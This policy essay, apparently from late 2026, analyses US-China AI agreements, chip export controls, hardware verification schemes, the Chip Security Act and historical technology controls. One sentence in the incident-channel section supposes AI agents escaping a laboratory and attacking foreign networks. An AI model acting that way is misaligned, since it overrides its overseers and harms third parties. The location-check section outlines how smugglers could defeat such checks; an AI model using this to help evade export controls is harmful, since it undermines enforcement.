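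Trump told NBC afterwards that both leaders thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also quotes him as saying that they "didn't get into the definition". The next day Bessent described a more specific agreement, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

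The Chinese account is vaguer. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, an official report from the news agency Xinhua, Xiong (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI security risks and keep AI under human control. The report mentions no agreement on military decisions. The promise is weak because only one side has spelled it out, though Beijing may well accept Bessent's description.

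The promise is also loosely worded. An officer who approves a list of 500 targets in one minute is arguably "involved", and each government can decide which operations are major. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the promise would work in practice.

The incident channel could be more useful, because both governments would want a warning if AI agents escaped from a laboratory and began to attack foreign networks. Without one, the victim might think the other state had attacked deliberately. But two days before the Shenzhen meeting, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In February 2023, after the United States shot down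 a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined the Pentagon's request for a call. An AI channel therefore needs named officials on duty at both ends, a list of events that they must report and a deadline for replying.

### What a sequence of events can show

Joe Biden and Xi had agreed to earlier official talks on AI in November 2023, a month after Washington restricted more chips. Delegations met in Geneva in May 2024, and the Chinese side complained there about American restrictions on China's AI industry. The Biden administration held no second round. Still, in November 2024 the two leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

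| Change in American controls | Agreement on AI |
|---|---|
| October 2023: more chips restricted | November 2023: leaders agree to talks, which lead to one round in May 2024 |
| December 2024: high-bandwidth memory restricted | November 2024: leaders agree on human control of nuclear decisions |
| January 2026: H200 rules relaxed | May 2026: governments agree to an AI dialogue |
| November 2026: renting of chips abroad restricted | Three days later: "minimum guardrails" and, according to Bessent, human involvement in military decisions |

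Agreements have followed both stricter and looser controls, and one came shortly before a stricter control, so new controls do not always end cooperation. China does sometimes suspend talks in protest, as it did with the United States on nuclear arms control in July 2024, though that was over American arms sales to Taiwan. Its decision to carry on in November 2026 is more informative because it could have shown anger by suspending talks again.

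This evidence is limited. Xi was hosting an international summit and would have embarrassed himself by cancelling. Officials had presumably prepared most of the meeting before Washington announced the rule. The reaction may also come later. The trade truce expires on 10 January, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the chip restrictions to test the improved relationship. Without the controls, the Geneva talks might have continued, or the 2026 guardrails might have been defined.

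The evidence for leverage is weaker still. There is no public record in any of these cases of China accepting a safety measure in return for a relaxed control. Washington's main offer in 2026 was the H200, but Bessent described a "paucity of orders" for it as China builds its own chips, so the offer gave Washington little leverage. China was also applying pressure. The day before Bessent's June speech, it banned exports of dual-use goods to ten American organisations, including two leading rare-earth companies, yet the AI dialogue went ahead.

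Much of the vagueness came from Washington. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and in Shenzhen he said he would not allow strong regulation of superintelligence. Giving China unlimited chips would not have removed that obstacle.

Governments may also prefer to start with easier subjects. George Chen, a consultant quoted by Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, thinks progress on farm trade could build trust for harder issues such as chips. If he is right, trade deals could help AI safety more than either side of the debate over export controls assumes.

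The first claim would have clearer support if China postponed a scheduled session on model testing and gave a new chip rule as the reason. The second would have clearer support if China accepted outside testing of its most capable models in return for a fixed number of licences.

### Chips as the basis of a treaty

A limit on training very large AI models would be easier to check than a rule that an officer must consider each missile strike first, since outsiders can't tell from a strike whether anyone did. Training takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, and few companies make the chips. Several proposals, including the Secure Chips Agreement, would use this reliance on chips to make export controls part of a treaty. Designs differ, but the basic exchange gives a country dependable access to advanced chips if it accepts checks on how it uses them.

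A full system would have four parts:

1. Manufacturers give each advanced chip a secret key and record who bought it.
2. Inspectors, or the chips themselves, confirm where the chips are.
3. The chips keep a record of their work that nobody can alter unnoticed.
4. A country that refuses the checks gets no more chips.

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests a way to check whether developers are keeping to agreed limits on training. Chips could occasionally store a short digital fingerprint of the model they are training, while the developer keeps a full record of the training run. Inspectors could later take a sample of chips, read the fingerprints and repeat small parts of the training to see whether the record matches. They would not have to watch the data centre all the time, but they would need a secure place to examine the record so that the model could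 not be stolen.

In a 2025 report on security features for AI chips, Onni Aarne and James Petrie distinguish treaties in which chips only supply evidence from treaties in which chips also enforce the rules. Chips that enforce the rules would block prohibited computations, and the parties would change the rules by sending signed updates. Enforcement would be faster, but whoever could sign updates would control everyone's computing. China would be unlikely to accept this arrangement unless each update required both Chinese and US signatures.

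A domestic Chinese chip industry weakens such a treaty. The fourth part's threat to cut off chip supplies becomes less effective, because a country with its own supply can survive a cut-off. The register in the first part also becomes incomplete, since China could leave some of its own chips out.

Even a small industry is enough for that. Suppose a treaty bans secret training runs of more than 10^26 operations. About 29,000 H100s could complete one in 100 days. If Nvidia made the equivalent of 10 million H100s a year, then Huawei, at one twenty-fifth of that, would make 400,000. China could break the limit by hiding

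29,000 ÷ 400,000 ≈ 7%

of a single year's production. To prevent this, inspectors would have to count chips at Chinese factories, and Beijing would surely demand the same access to American data centres. Two countries that make their own chips could still agree to this. They would be relying on mutual inspection, though, and Washington's control of supply would no longer help much.

So a treaty that depends on supply is easier to enforce now than it will be once Huawei can make enough chips. Chinese officials know this, which gives them a reason to wait. They would also have little interest in checks that left China permanently second, an objection Salib and Goldstein raise to deals on pacing. China would have a better reason to sign early if the offer improved with compliance, for example with more chips after each year of successful inspections.

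### How a location check works

A chip's location is the simplest thing to check, and checking it would help enforce ordinary export controls even without a treaty. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* describes location verification as a key proposal for countering large-scale smuggling.

A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the time this takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so a round trip of t milliseconds means that the distance is at most

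d = 200 × t ÷ 2 = 100t km

A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. The chip is usually much closer than that, because indirect cable routes and processing by routers and the chip itself slow the reply. An owner can easily make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer without a faster route.

The check is therefore good at proving that a chip is near a server and poor at proving anything else. How useful that is depends on how close the chip is supposed to be to China:

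| Where the chip should be | Approximate distance to mainland China or Hainan | Longest round trip that rules them out |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1,950 km | 19.5 milliseconds |
| Bangkok | 820 km | 8.2 milliseconds |
| Hanoi | 130 km | 1.3 milliseconds |

These figures assume a trusted server in the same city. The Singapore limit is easy to meet on an ordinary network. In Hanoi, a busy router could use up the whole allowance, so honest owners would often fail the check.

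A smuggler could beat the fibre limit by using radio for part of the route, since radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond. To rule this out, the server has to allow 150 km for each millisecond of the round trip instead of 100. The Singapore limit then falls to 13 milliseconds, which is still practical.

Smugglers can get around the check in other ways. Someone who extracts a chip's secret key can have a small computer in Singapore answer the check while the chip runs in Shenzhen. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip from the internet. This would look suspicious, but hospitals and defence companies sometimes keep their machines offline for good reasons. A new requirement would also do little about chips already smuggled into China, because it would only work if their owners installed an update that was against their own interests.

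A location check also cannot detect a Chinese company renting a chip in Malaysia, because the chip is where it should be. Chinese companies seem to rent about as much compute as all smuggled chips provide, so even a perfect location check would address only about half of the problem.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require such checks. On 8 December 2026 negotiators published this year's defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It includes the Chip Security Act and two other bills on exports of chips and chipmaking machines. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) notes that the defence bill still had to go through the House Rules Committee and final votes in both chambers. AIAIAI.FYI's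 *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the controls within days.

The version that a House committee passed in March does not require signals from the chip. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, explains that the Commerce Department could choose among several methods, including on-site audits. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists statements by the company as another option. That option would be the weakest, since a smuggler who forges invoices can also sign a false statement. Commerce would have up to a year after the law passed to impose the requirement.

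Rehman disclaims any legal expertise but makes a good practical criticism. The March text calls for "periodic" audits, which owners may be able to predict, so they could move the evidence before an inspector arrived. Random checks work much better. If a fraction f of the registered chips is missing and an inspector asks to see n chips chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is

1 − (1 − f)^n

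If 1% of the chips in a stock are missing, inspectors who check 300 at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The same holds for a stock of 100,000 chips or a million, so inspections need not be very expensive. However, they must be unannounced, and if only 0.1% were missing, the same confidence would take about 3,000 checks.

In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's own experts told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this". His account is easy to believe because the physics is simple and the chips already contain the necessary kind of key, though he has an interest in saying so and Nvidia put nothing in writing. It is harder to know how well the system would withstand people trying to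 defeat it.

Putting export controls into a statute could also make them harder to bargain with. A president can relax a BIS rule in exchange for a concession, but would need Congress to change a law unless that law allowed exceptions. Supporters who value controls as leverage should therefore want the statute to allow exceptions.

### China's complaint to Nvidia

China objected to tracking before any law required it. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in the H20. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features, as well as claims that Nvidia could already locate chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches.

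The timing suggests that the regulator also had a commercial motive. Washington had agreed only about two weeks earlier to let Nvidia sell the H20 again, and official doubts about the chip's safety helped Huawei. But the worry was also reasonable. No government would want its banks to rely on chips that a rival could locate or switch off, and American lawmakers were openly proposing to make chips locatable.

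Location checks imposed by one country are a poor start for a treaty, because a Chinese buyer has no way to know that a feature reports only the country where the chip is. A jointly designed feature, with published code and hardware that both sides could take apart, would address much of that concern. But it would take years to develop, and Washington would have to let Chinese engineers look closely at part of an advanced American chip.

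### Location reports and remote disabling

People don't keep data-centre chips at home, so a report that one is somewhere in Malaysia reveals almost nothing about a person. Tracking would intrude much more on privacy if it also covered smaller machines. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card sold mainly to gamers, has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 5,300, above the main licensing threshold of 4,800. A rule that tracked every chip above the threshold would therefore collect location reports from people's homes.

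Legislators can avoid most of this by exempting consumer cards and limiting what the server records. Officials enforcing a ban on exports to China need to know only whether the chip passed the test, not its exact position, its owner's network address or a history of every reply.

Remote disabling is a much greater power. The clause on diversion that Rehman quotes requires a way to verify where chips are, not a way to switch them off, but some supporters of hardware controls want both. Errors would be common even with a good test. Suppose 10,000 out of a million chips are in the wrong country, and the test catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

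| | Chips | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| In the wrong country | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Where they should be | 990,000 | 9,900 |

More than half of the flagged chips would belong to innocent owners. A flag is therefore a good reason to send an inspector, but it does not justify automatically shutting down a server that might belong to a hospital.

Foreign buyers worry more about deliberate use of a kill switch in their chips than about accidental shutdowns. After the June directive on Anthropic's models, open-weight models seemed to protect buyers from a sudden cut-off. A kill switch would remove that protection because it could disable the chips that run the models. It would also be a valuable target for hackers, since a stolen signing key could disable data centres in many countries at once. Any treaty that includes such a switch should require several parties to approve its use and a delay that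 gives owners time to appeal.

### Identifying the customers of cloud companies

Usually only the cloud provider can tell who is renting a chip, so controls on remote access depend on customer identification. In January 2024 BIS proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and record their names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. Companies would have to ask every customer, including Americans, to find out who is foreign.

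Most users would find this a nuisance, but for some it could be dangerous. A journalist in exile may rent a small server to publish documents about her government, and a record linking her name to that server could reach the government through a court order, a dishonest employee or a data breach. Keeping such a record doesn't help prevent the training of a dangerous model, which takes vastly more compute than hosting a website.

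Applying the rule only to customers who use more than 10^24 operations would protect her. At the speed assumed earlier for face recognition, one H100 performs about 10^21 useful operations in a month. Even a limit ten times lower, to catch split training runs, would allow about 96 H100s for a month, which would cost nearly $140,000 at $2 an hour for each chip. Very few journalists, students or small companies spend that much, so the rule could exempt them with little loss of security.

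Data centres can still refuse customers unfairly under a threshold. Since the November rule, large Chinese customers can complicate a data centre's chip supply. Ownership can be hard to trace, so a cautious manager in Kuala Lumpur may find it easier to reject any company whose directors have Chinese names. Governments could reduce this risk by publishing what evidence of ownership they will accept and giving rejected customers a way to appeal.

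Customer records would become even more sensitive under a treaty. If the United States and China checked each other's data centres, each government might ask for the names of the people and companies that used them. Chinese security officials could then learn which exiled activists rent American servers, and American investigators could learn which scientists still work with Chinese universities. Inspectors checking a limit on training need to know how much compute a data centre used for its largest runs, and they can exchange those totals without naming customers.

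## What earlier technology controls did

A bargain over chips assumes that one country can keep a technology from another for years. Governments have often tried this. During the Cold War, Western controls made advanced computers scarcer in the Soviet Union and helped keep the number of nuclear-armed countries low. American controls on encryption had collapsed by 2000, and American power over satellites and navigation signals pushed other countries to build their own systems. Controls lasted longest on equipment that was expensive to copy and came from few suppliers, which suggests that controls on chips are more likely to last than controls on models that anyone can download.

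### CoCom and Soviet computing

In 1949 the United States and its Western European allies formed the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes CoCom as an informal group that had no treaty, required unanimous decisions and could not punish its members. CoCom's embargo list grew from 86 items in 1949 to 285 during the Korean War, shrank to 118 by July 1958 and later settled at around 150.

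CoCom members could ask the others to approve the sale of a listed item. In 1977 they considered 1,087 requests, approved 836 and refused 31. Applicants withdrew 44, and the rest were still pending. The United States objected to 30 of the 31 refused requests, but its own companies accounted for 419 of all requests, largely because they led the world in computers. The low refusal rate makes CoCom look more permissive than it was, because governments often did not submit difficult cases.

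CoCom restricted computers partly by speed. Cain, in *Computers and the Cold War*, describes how Washington kept Britain in the system by letting it sell slower computers to the East while strictly controlling faster ones. But a speed limit meant for rare machines soon covered ordinary ones, so governments had to keep raising it. The United States went on doing this after CoCom closed in 1994. For civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia, it raised the licensing threshold from 7,000 million theoretical operations per second in early 1996 to 190,000 million in early 2002. That is a 27-fold increase in six years, so the threshold doubled every

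6 × ln 2 ÷ ln 27 ≈ 1.3 years

An export limit that rises as the technology improves keeps the buyer a few years behind, while a fixed limit, like the 2023 AI chip thresholds, lets the gap grow.

Asia Times cites estimates that the Soviet Union had fallen at least seven years behind in electronics by the mid-1980s, and attributes much of the gap to CoCom. Time reported that Moscow put $10 billion into its computer industry between 1970 and 1975, and that the industry had an estimated 80 plants and 300,000 workers, so lack of money is a poor explanation for the gap.

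*Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979) attributes most of the Soviet lag in computing to Soviet choices. The Soviet armed forces could have had better computers in the early 1960s but did not make them a priority. Soviet factories built perhaps 3,000 of the M-20 and its successor over about 15 years, while IBM built more than 14,000 of one series between 1960 and 1963. When the Soviet bloc later decided to copy IBM's System/360, the work took as long as IBM had taken to develop the original. Goodman saw no effective way to deny the bloc the software, because IBM had thousands of customers worldwide and much of the documentation was public.

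Soviet organisations also made poor use of the computers they had. Planners rewarded factories for the number of processors they built, so manufacturers had little reason to look after customers, and some repairs took a year. A research institute in Uzbekistan ran its computer, which kept overheating, for three hours a day instead of the planned fifteen. Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* cites Soviet archives showing that a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism agency and the Olympic Committee all tried to get the same IBM computer, and buyers often outbid each other.

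*Minding the Gap*, a thesis on the 1960s, concludes that both Eastern and Western policies maintained and widened the technology gap. That seems the fairest conclusion. CoCom harmed an industry that was already badly organised, and would probably have done much less harm if the industry had been well organised.

The best-known breach involved machine tools. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case* reports that in the early 1980s Tekmashimport, a Soviet trading organisation linked to the KGB, bought advanced milling machines that could cut smoother and therefore quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine of Japan supplied the machines, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied their computer controls. Galeev and Sastry write that the export papers described the Norwegian goods as spare parts for a civilian plant and the Japanese machines as older, unrestricted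 models.

Norwegian police then found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had also sold the Soviet Union 140 milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. In response, Congress barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years, but by then the Soviet navy already had its propellers. The machines may not be the only reason Soviet submarines became quieter. The submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived, and an American spy ring had told Moscow how easily the US Navy could hear them.

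A navy needs only a few such machines, so a control on them can fail even if only a few get through. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, so a smuggler who gets a few hundred through achieves much less.

President Carter tried to use computer exports to protect human rights in July 1978, although CoCom did not exist for that purpose. After Soviet courts convicted the dissidents Anatoly Shcharansky and Alexander Ginzburg, he cancelled the sale of an American computer to Tass, the Soviet news agency, which wanted it for the Moscow Olympics. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Carter Takes Economic Action Against the Soviet Union* reports that Senator Frank Church shared the outrage but doubted that the reprisal would work. Carter reversed his decision in April 1979, and a French company eventually got the contract. Moscow released Ginzburg that same April in exchange for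 two convicted spies, but held Shcharansky until 1986.

Scarce computers may even have helped the Soviet authorities keep control. Goodman thought good computer services would need thousands of organisations to deal with each other directly, and that this could create pressure for wider reform. Wellman (1989) opens *A Chip in the Curtain* with a chapter on why computer technology was a danger to the Soviet Union. Neither argument applies easily to China, where the authorities have let companies use computers freely and have built a surveillance system with them.

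The effects on safety are harder to trace. CoCom's industrial list covered air traffic control equipment, which has military uses but also prevents collisions. Nobody seems to have measured whether the restrictions caused deaths.

China differs from the Soviet Union in almost every respect that made CoCom effective. Its companies compete for customers and sell abroad, and Galeev and Sastry add that China can recruit specialists from firms such as ASML and TSMC. Such recruits matter because expertise can be worth more than equipment, a distinction Gustafson (1981) drew in his study of Soviet industry, *Selling the Russians the Rope?*. But modern AI chips are harder to make than any Soviet-era computer was, and the West's lead in chipmaking equipment does not depend on Chinese companies being badly run.

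### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption software turns a message into a form that only someone with the right key can read. For years the United States regulated strong encryption as a weapon because it wanted to read foreign communications. In the 1990s, American companies could easily export only weak encryption, typically with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values.

That was far too few. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that tried about 90 billion keys a second:

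| Key length | Time to try every key on that machine |
|---|---|
| 40 bits | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 9 days |
| 128 bits | About 10^20 years |

The controls could not stop people abroad from getting strong encryption, because the mathematics was public and a competent programmer anywhere could write the software. Supporters of PGP, a popular encryption program, printed its source code in books, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages. Foreign companies also sold strong encryption products. In January 2000 the US government let companies export most commercial encryption of any strength after a technical review, and lifted most restrictions on exporting published source code.

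The rules also restricted speech. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish his encryption program, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995. In May 1999 two of three appeal judges agreed that source code can be protected expression and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on it. But the court withdrew that opinion to let a larger panel rehear the case, the government loosened the rules, and the lawsuit ended without a binding decision. People who cite Bernstein as settling that code is speech therefore overstate it, although another appeals court reached a similar conclusion about source code in 2000.

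A court might treat model weights differently from source code, because people cannot read billions of numbers the way they read code. Still, Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, acknowledges in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* that limits on open models raise free-speech problems.

The damage to safety appeared fifteen years after the controls ended. Engineers had built "export-grade" encryption for foreign customers into the standard that protects web traffic. Many servers still supported this encryption in 2015, when researchers discovered two ways to exploit it.

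The FREAK attack targeted RSA, a method whose security depends on large numbers being hard to split into their prime factors. An attacker on the network altered the opening messages between a browser and a server to make them use an old 512-bit export key. Researchers could factor such a key in hours with about $100 of rented computing. When they announced the flaw, more than a third of secure web servers with trusted certificates were vulnerable, including the one hosting the National Security Agency's website.

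Logjam, announced two months later, used the same trick on Diffie-Hellman, another way for two computers to agree on a key. Many servers relied on the same 512-bit prime number. After about a week of calculations for that number, an attacker could break each connection in about a minute. About 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable at first.

A rule meant to let American spies read foreign messages exposed Americans too, long after its purpose had gone. The later Wassenaar rules on intrusion software also burdened people trying to make computers safer. The danger comes from weakening a security feature, which selling a slower product doesn't do. An old H20 still running in a data centre makes nobody less safe, but a kill switch built into the chip could.

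Published model weights spread much like encryption software, but a capable model is much harder to create. One good programmer could write an encryption program, whereas training a frontier model takes a great many chips.

### Satellites after 1999

In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral crashed into a village near the launch site. Chinese officials reported six deaths. Loral's engineers helped review the accident, and investigators in Washington later concluded that American advice could help China improve its missiles. Congress moved commercial satellites and their parts back to the State Department's list of weapons from March 1999, so American companies needed a weapons licence to sell even a television satellite to an ally.

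European companies gained from the new rules. The Economist reported in 2008 that the American share of commercial satellite manufacturing had fallen from an average of 83% before 1999 to 50%. The rules probably caused only part of the fall. The telecoms crash of 2001 hurt the whole industry, European manufacturers were improving anyway, and customers order so few large satellites that market shares change sharply from year to year.

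A product designed to avoid the rules provides better evidence. The French company Alcatel, whose space business later became part of Thales Alenia Space, developed satellites that it advertised as free of restricted American parts. Chinese rockets launched several of them from 2005. The claim turned out to be wrong, even though the company had a strong commercial reason to avoid American parts. In 2013 the American supplier Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million for unauthorised exports, which included parts for these satellites, and Thales gave up the product line.

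China lost most of its Western launch business because of the controls. But it sold its own satellites to Nigeria and Venezuela, and its main family of rockets had no launch failure from late 1996 until 2009. Some of that reliability may have come from advice American engineers had already given. In 2014 Washington moved most commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's list, though it still barred their export to China. Brookings argues that poorly designed controls have often weakened the lead they were supposed to protect, and the satellite rules did so where they restricted sales to allies.

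The controls had a modest effect on rights. Universities that built scientific satellites had to consider whether foreign students could see technical details, much as AI laboratories now do.

The more serious problem was that safety advice could also improve weapons. When an engineer explains why a rocket failed, the same advice can save villagers' lives and make a missile more reliable. Similarly, tests that draw out an AI model's full ability to attack networks can inform both safety work and attacks.

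Nvidia has no European rival comparable to the ones Loral faced, so foreign buyers who are refused its chips have fewer alternatives. The satellite case is a closer match for AI models, because a customer who loses access to an American model can switch to an open Chinese one the same day and may not return.

### Satellite navigation

The US government could degrade or deny GPS, its satellite navigation system, so the reliability of receivers in other countries depended on American policy. Until May 2000, the US military deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, so that positions could be wrong by up to about 100 metres. It kept the accurate signal for itself and its allies.

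American control of GPS worried both rivals and allies. A retired Chinese colonel later said that the army had lost track of two missiles fired near Taiwan in 1996 and blamed an interruption of GPS. The story is hard to confirm, and the incident cannot explain why China started its own system, BeiDou, which Beijing had approved in 1994. The European Union began to plan its own system, Galileo, in 1999. Supporters wanted the commercial benefits and feared dependence on a foreign military, and the French president, Jacques Chirac, warned that Europe might become a vassal of the United States.

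President Clinton ended the deliberate blurring of civilian GPS signals in 2000, and in 2007 Washington announced that new satellites would not be able to do it. The EU and China still kept building their own navigation systems. Galileo offered its first services in December 2016, and BeiDou covered the whole world from 2020. The US could still deny them service for about two decades after they decided to build alternatives, but its promise not to do so did little to change their minds. The June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models may also lead others to seek alternatives, even though Washington soon withdrew it.

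Having several satellite navigation systems was arguably safer than having one. In 2004 the United States and the EU agreed on compatible civilian signals, and most new phones can use several systems at once. When Galileo failed for about six days in July 2019, many users never noticed because their phones fell back on GPS. Separate AI supply chains could back each other up in a similar way if hospitals and power companies could move their work from one to the other, but that requires common standards, which competing governments have less reason to agree on for AI.

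Having its own satellite navigation system does not make a country's people freer. An ordinary receiver only receives signals, so it does not reveal its location to the satellites' operator. But in 2017 the authorities in one part of Xinjiang required drivers to install trackers that used BeiDou, China's system, and reported their location to the police. They could have done much the same with GPS.

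### Nuclear weapons and their locks

Controls on nuclear weapons have done better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. A nuclear weapon requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that produce these are large, expensive and fairly easy to detect.

The controls still failed several times. In 1946 the United States stopped sharing weapons information even with Britain, which tested its own bomb six years later. In 1974 India tested a device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their rules. But the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took enrichment designs from the Netherlands, and his network later sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

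Nuclear export controls were also supported by a treaty and security alliances that chip controls lack. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries accepted inspections and agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. Many, such as West Germany and Japan, also had a nuclear-armed ally. South Korea and Taiwan abandoned secret weapons programmes under American pressure, partly because they relied on the United States for protection. The Belfer Center's *Report of the Task Force on Nuclear Proliferation and U.S. National Security* (2025) warns that the tools for managing proliferation are weakening, partly because allies are less certain of American security commitments.

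Nuclear secrecy has also harmed rights, in ways that closely resemble Bernstein and the China Initiative. In 1979 the US government obtained a court order to stop The Progressive magazine from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, and dropped the case only after similar material appeared elsewhere. Twenty years later it jailed Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, for nine months, mostly in solitary confinement. He pleaded guilty to one of 59 charges, and the judge apologised to him.

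The most useful part of this history for AI safety is how the United States treated devices that made nuclear weapons safer. In the early 1960s, it began installing permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone without the right code from arming a weapon. McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that Washington had "some quiet cooperation" with Moscow on them. By most accounts, American officials told the Soviets only about the idea and why it mattered, and Soviet engineers built their own version.

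The United States was less willing to share the locks with other countries. Chinese officials reportedly asked for help with them in the 1990s, and the United States refused. After September 2001, it considered sharing them with Pakistan but provided other security equipment and training instead. A good lock sits deep inside the weapon, so engineers who help to fit one may learn about the bomb's design and reveal secrets of their own. Treaty obligations were another obstacle, because Pakistan is not a recognised nuclear power. Some Pakistanis also feared that an American lock could contain a hidden kill switch. China used the same reasoning when it complained about backdoors in Nvidia's H20 chip.

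These cases suggest that rivals can share the existence and purpose of a safety measure more easily than its engineering, which supports the proposals to divide AI safety research in a similar way. A lock also protects people only if its operators use it properly. Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer, said the Air Force had set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, although the Air Force denied this.

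Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed McGuire, thinks Washington may have had to choose in 2022 between treating China as an enemy by denying it chips and recruiting it to help keep powerful AI from terrorists and rogue states. McGuire replies that officials considered working with Beijing and decided against it. They believed that the United States could keep a lasting lead, and that China saw arms control as a tool America had used to make the Soviet Union lose the Cold War.

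The United States and the Soviet Union jointly sponsored the Non-Proliferation Treaty while CoCom was still restricting trade with the Soviet Union, so the choice may be less stark than Mallaby suggests. But both countries already had thousands of nuclear weapons, so the treaty protected a position they shared, which an AI agreement that preserved an American lead would not do.

### What makes a control last

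| Case | Cost of copying | Suppliers | Visible hardware | Military urgency for the target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers under CoCom | High for machines, low for software | Few, mostly American | Yes | High, though Soviet leaders were slow to see it | Helped to keep the Soviet bloc years behind |
| Encryption | Almost nothing | Anyone who could program | No | Moderate | Collapsed by 2000 |
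| Commercial satellites | High | Several, including European firms | Yes | Low | Customers found other suppliers |
| Satellite navigation | Very high | Two at first, the United States and Russia | Yes | High | Europe and China built their own in about two decades |
| Nuclear weapons | Very high | Few for the key materials and equipment | Yes | Very high for some, lower for countries with a nuclear-armed ally | Nine countries have them |

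Five cases are too few to separate the effects of these features, especially since products that are expensive to copy also tend to have few suppliers. Copying cost looks the most important, because denial failed most completely for the one product that people could copy for almost nothing. The number of suppliers comes next, because satellites were expensive to build and the American rules still failed to stop European companies from selling them. Visible hardware makes cheating easier to detect, but detection helps only if governments act on it, and Galeev and Sastry note that governments usually overlooked evasion of CoCom's rules.

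Technology controls fail sooner when the target government feels militarily threatened, because it will spend almost any amount on a substitute. China and Europe spent billions on their own satellite navigation systems even though GPS was free. Countries that gave up nuclear weapons usually had something else to rely on, such as an alliance. China has no such alternative in AI, and American officials have told it openly that they want the largest possible lead. Controls on AI are therefore less likely to last than the cost of copying the technology alone would suggest.

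AI chips have most in common with the computers that CoCom restricted. Both are physical products that buyers need in large numbers, and both improve so quickly that export thresholds need constant revision. The machines that make the chips are closer to uranium-enrichment equipment, because they are scarce and give their owner a lasting supply of what they produce. The chips themselves are less comparable to enriched uranium, because companies sell millions of them for ordinary civilian work and inspectors cannot inspect every data centre as they would an enrichment plant.

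The best comparison for an AI model depends on where it runs. A model that stays on its developer's servers is like GPS, because the owner can cut off a foreign user at once, but each cut-off gives other countries a reason to build a replacement. Published weights are like encryption software, which export licensing cannot recall once it is released. Abiri's description of AI as dual-use software that spreads like wildfire fits published weights, but it fits the chips needed to train the next model much less well.
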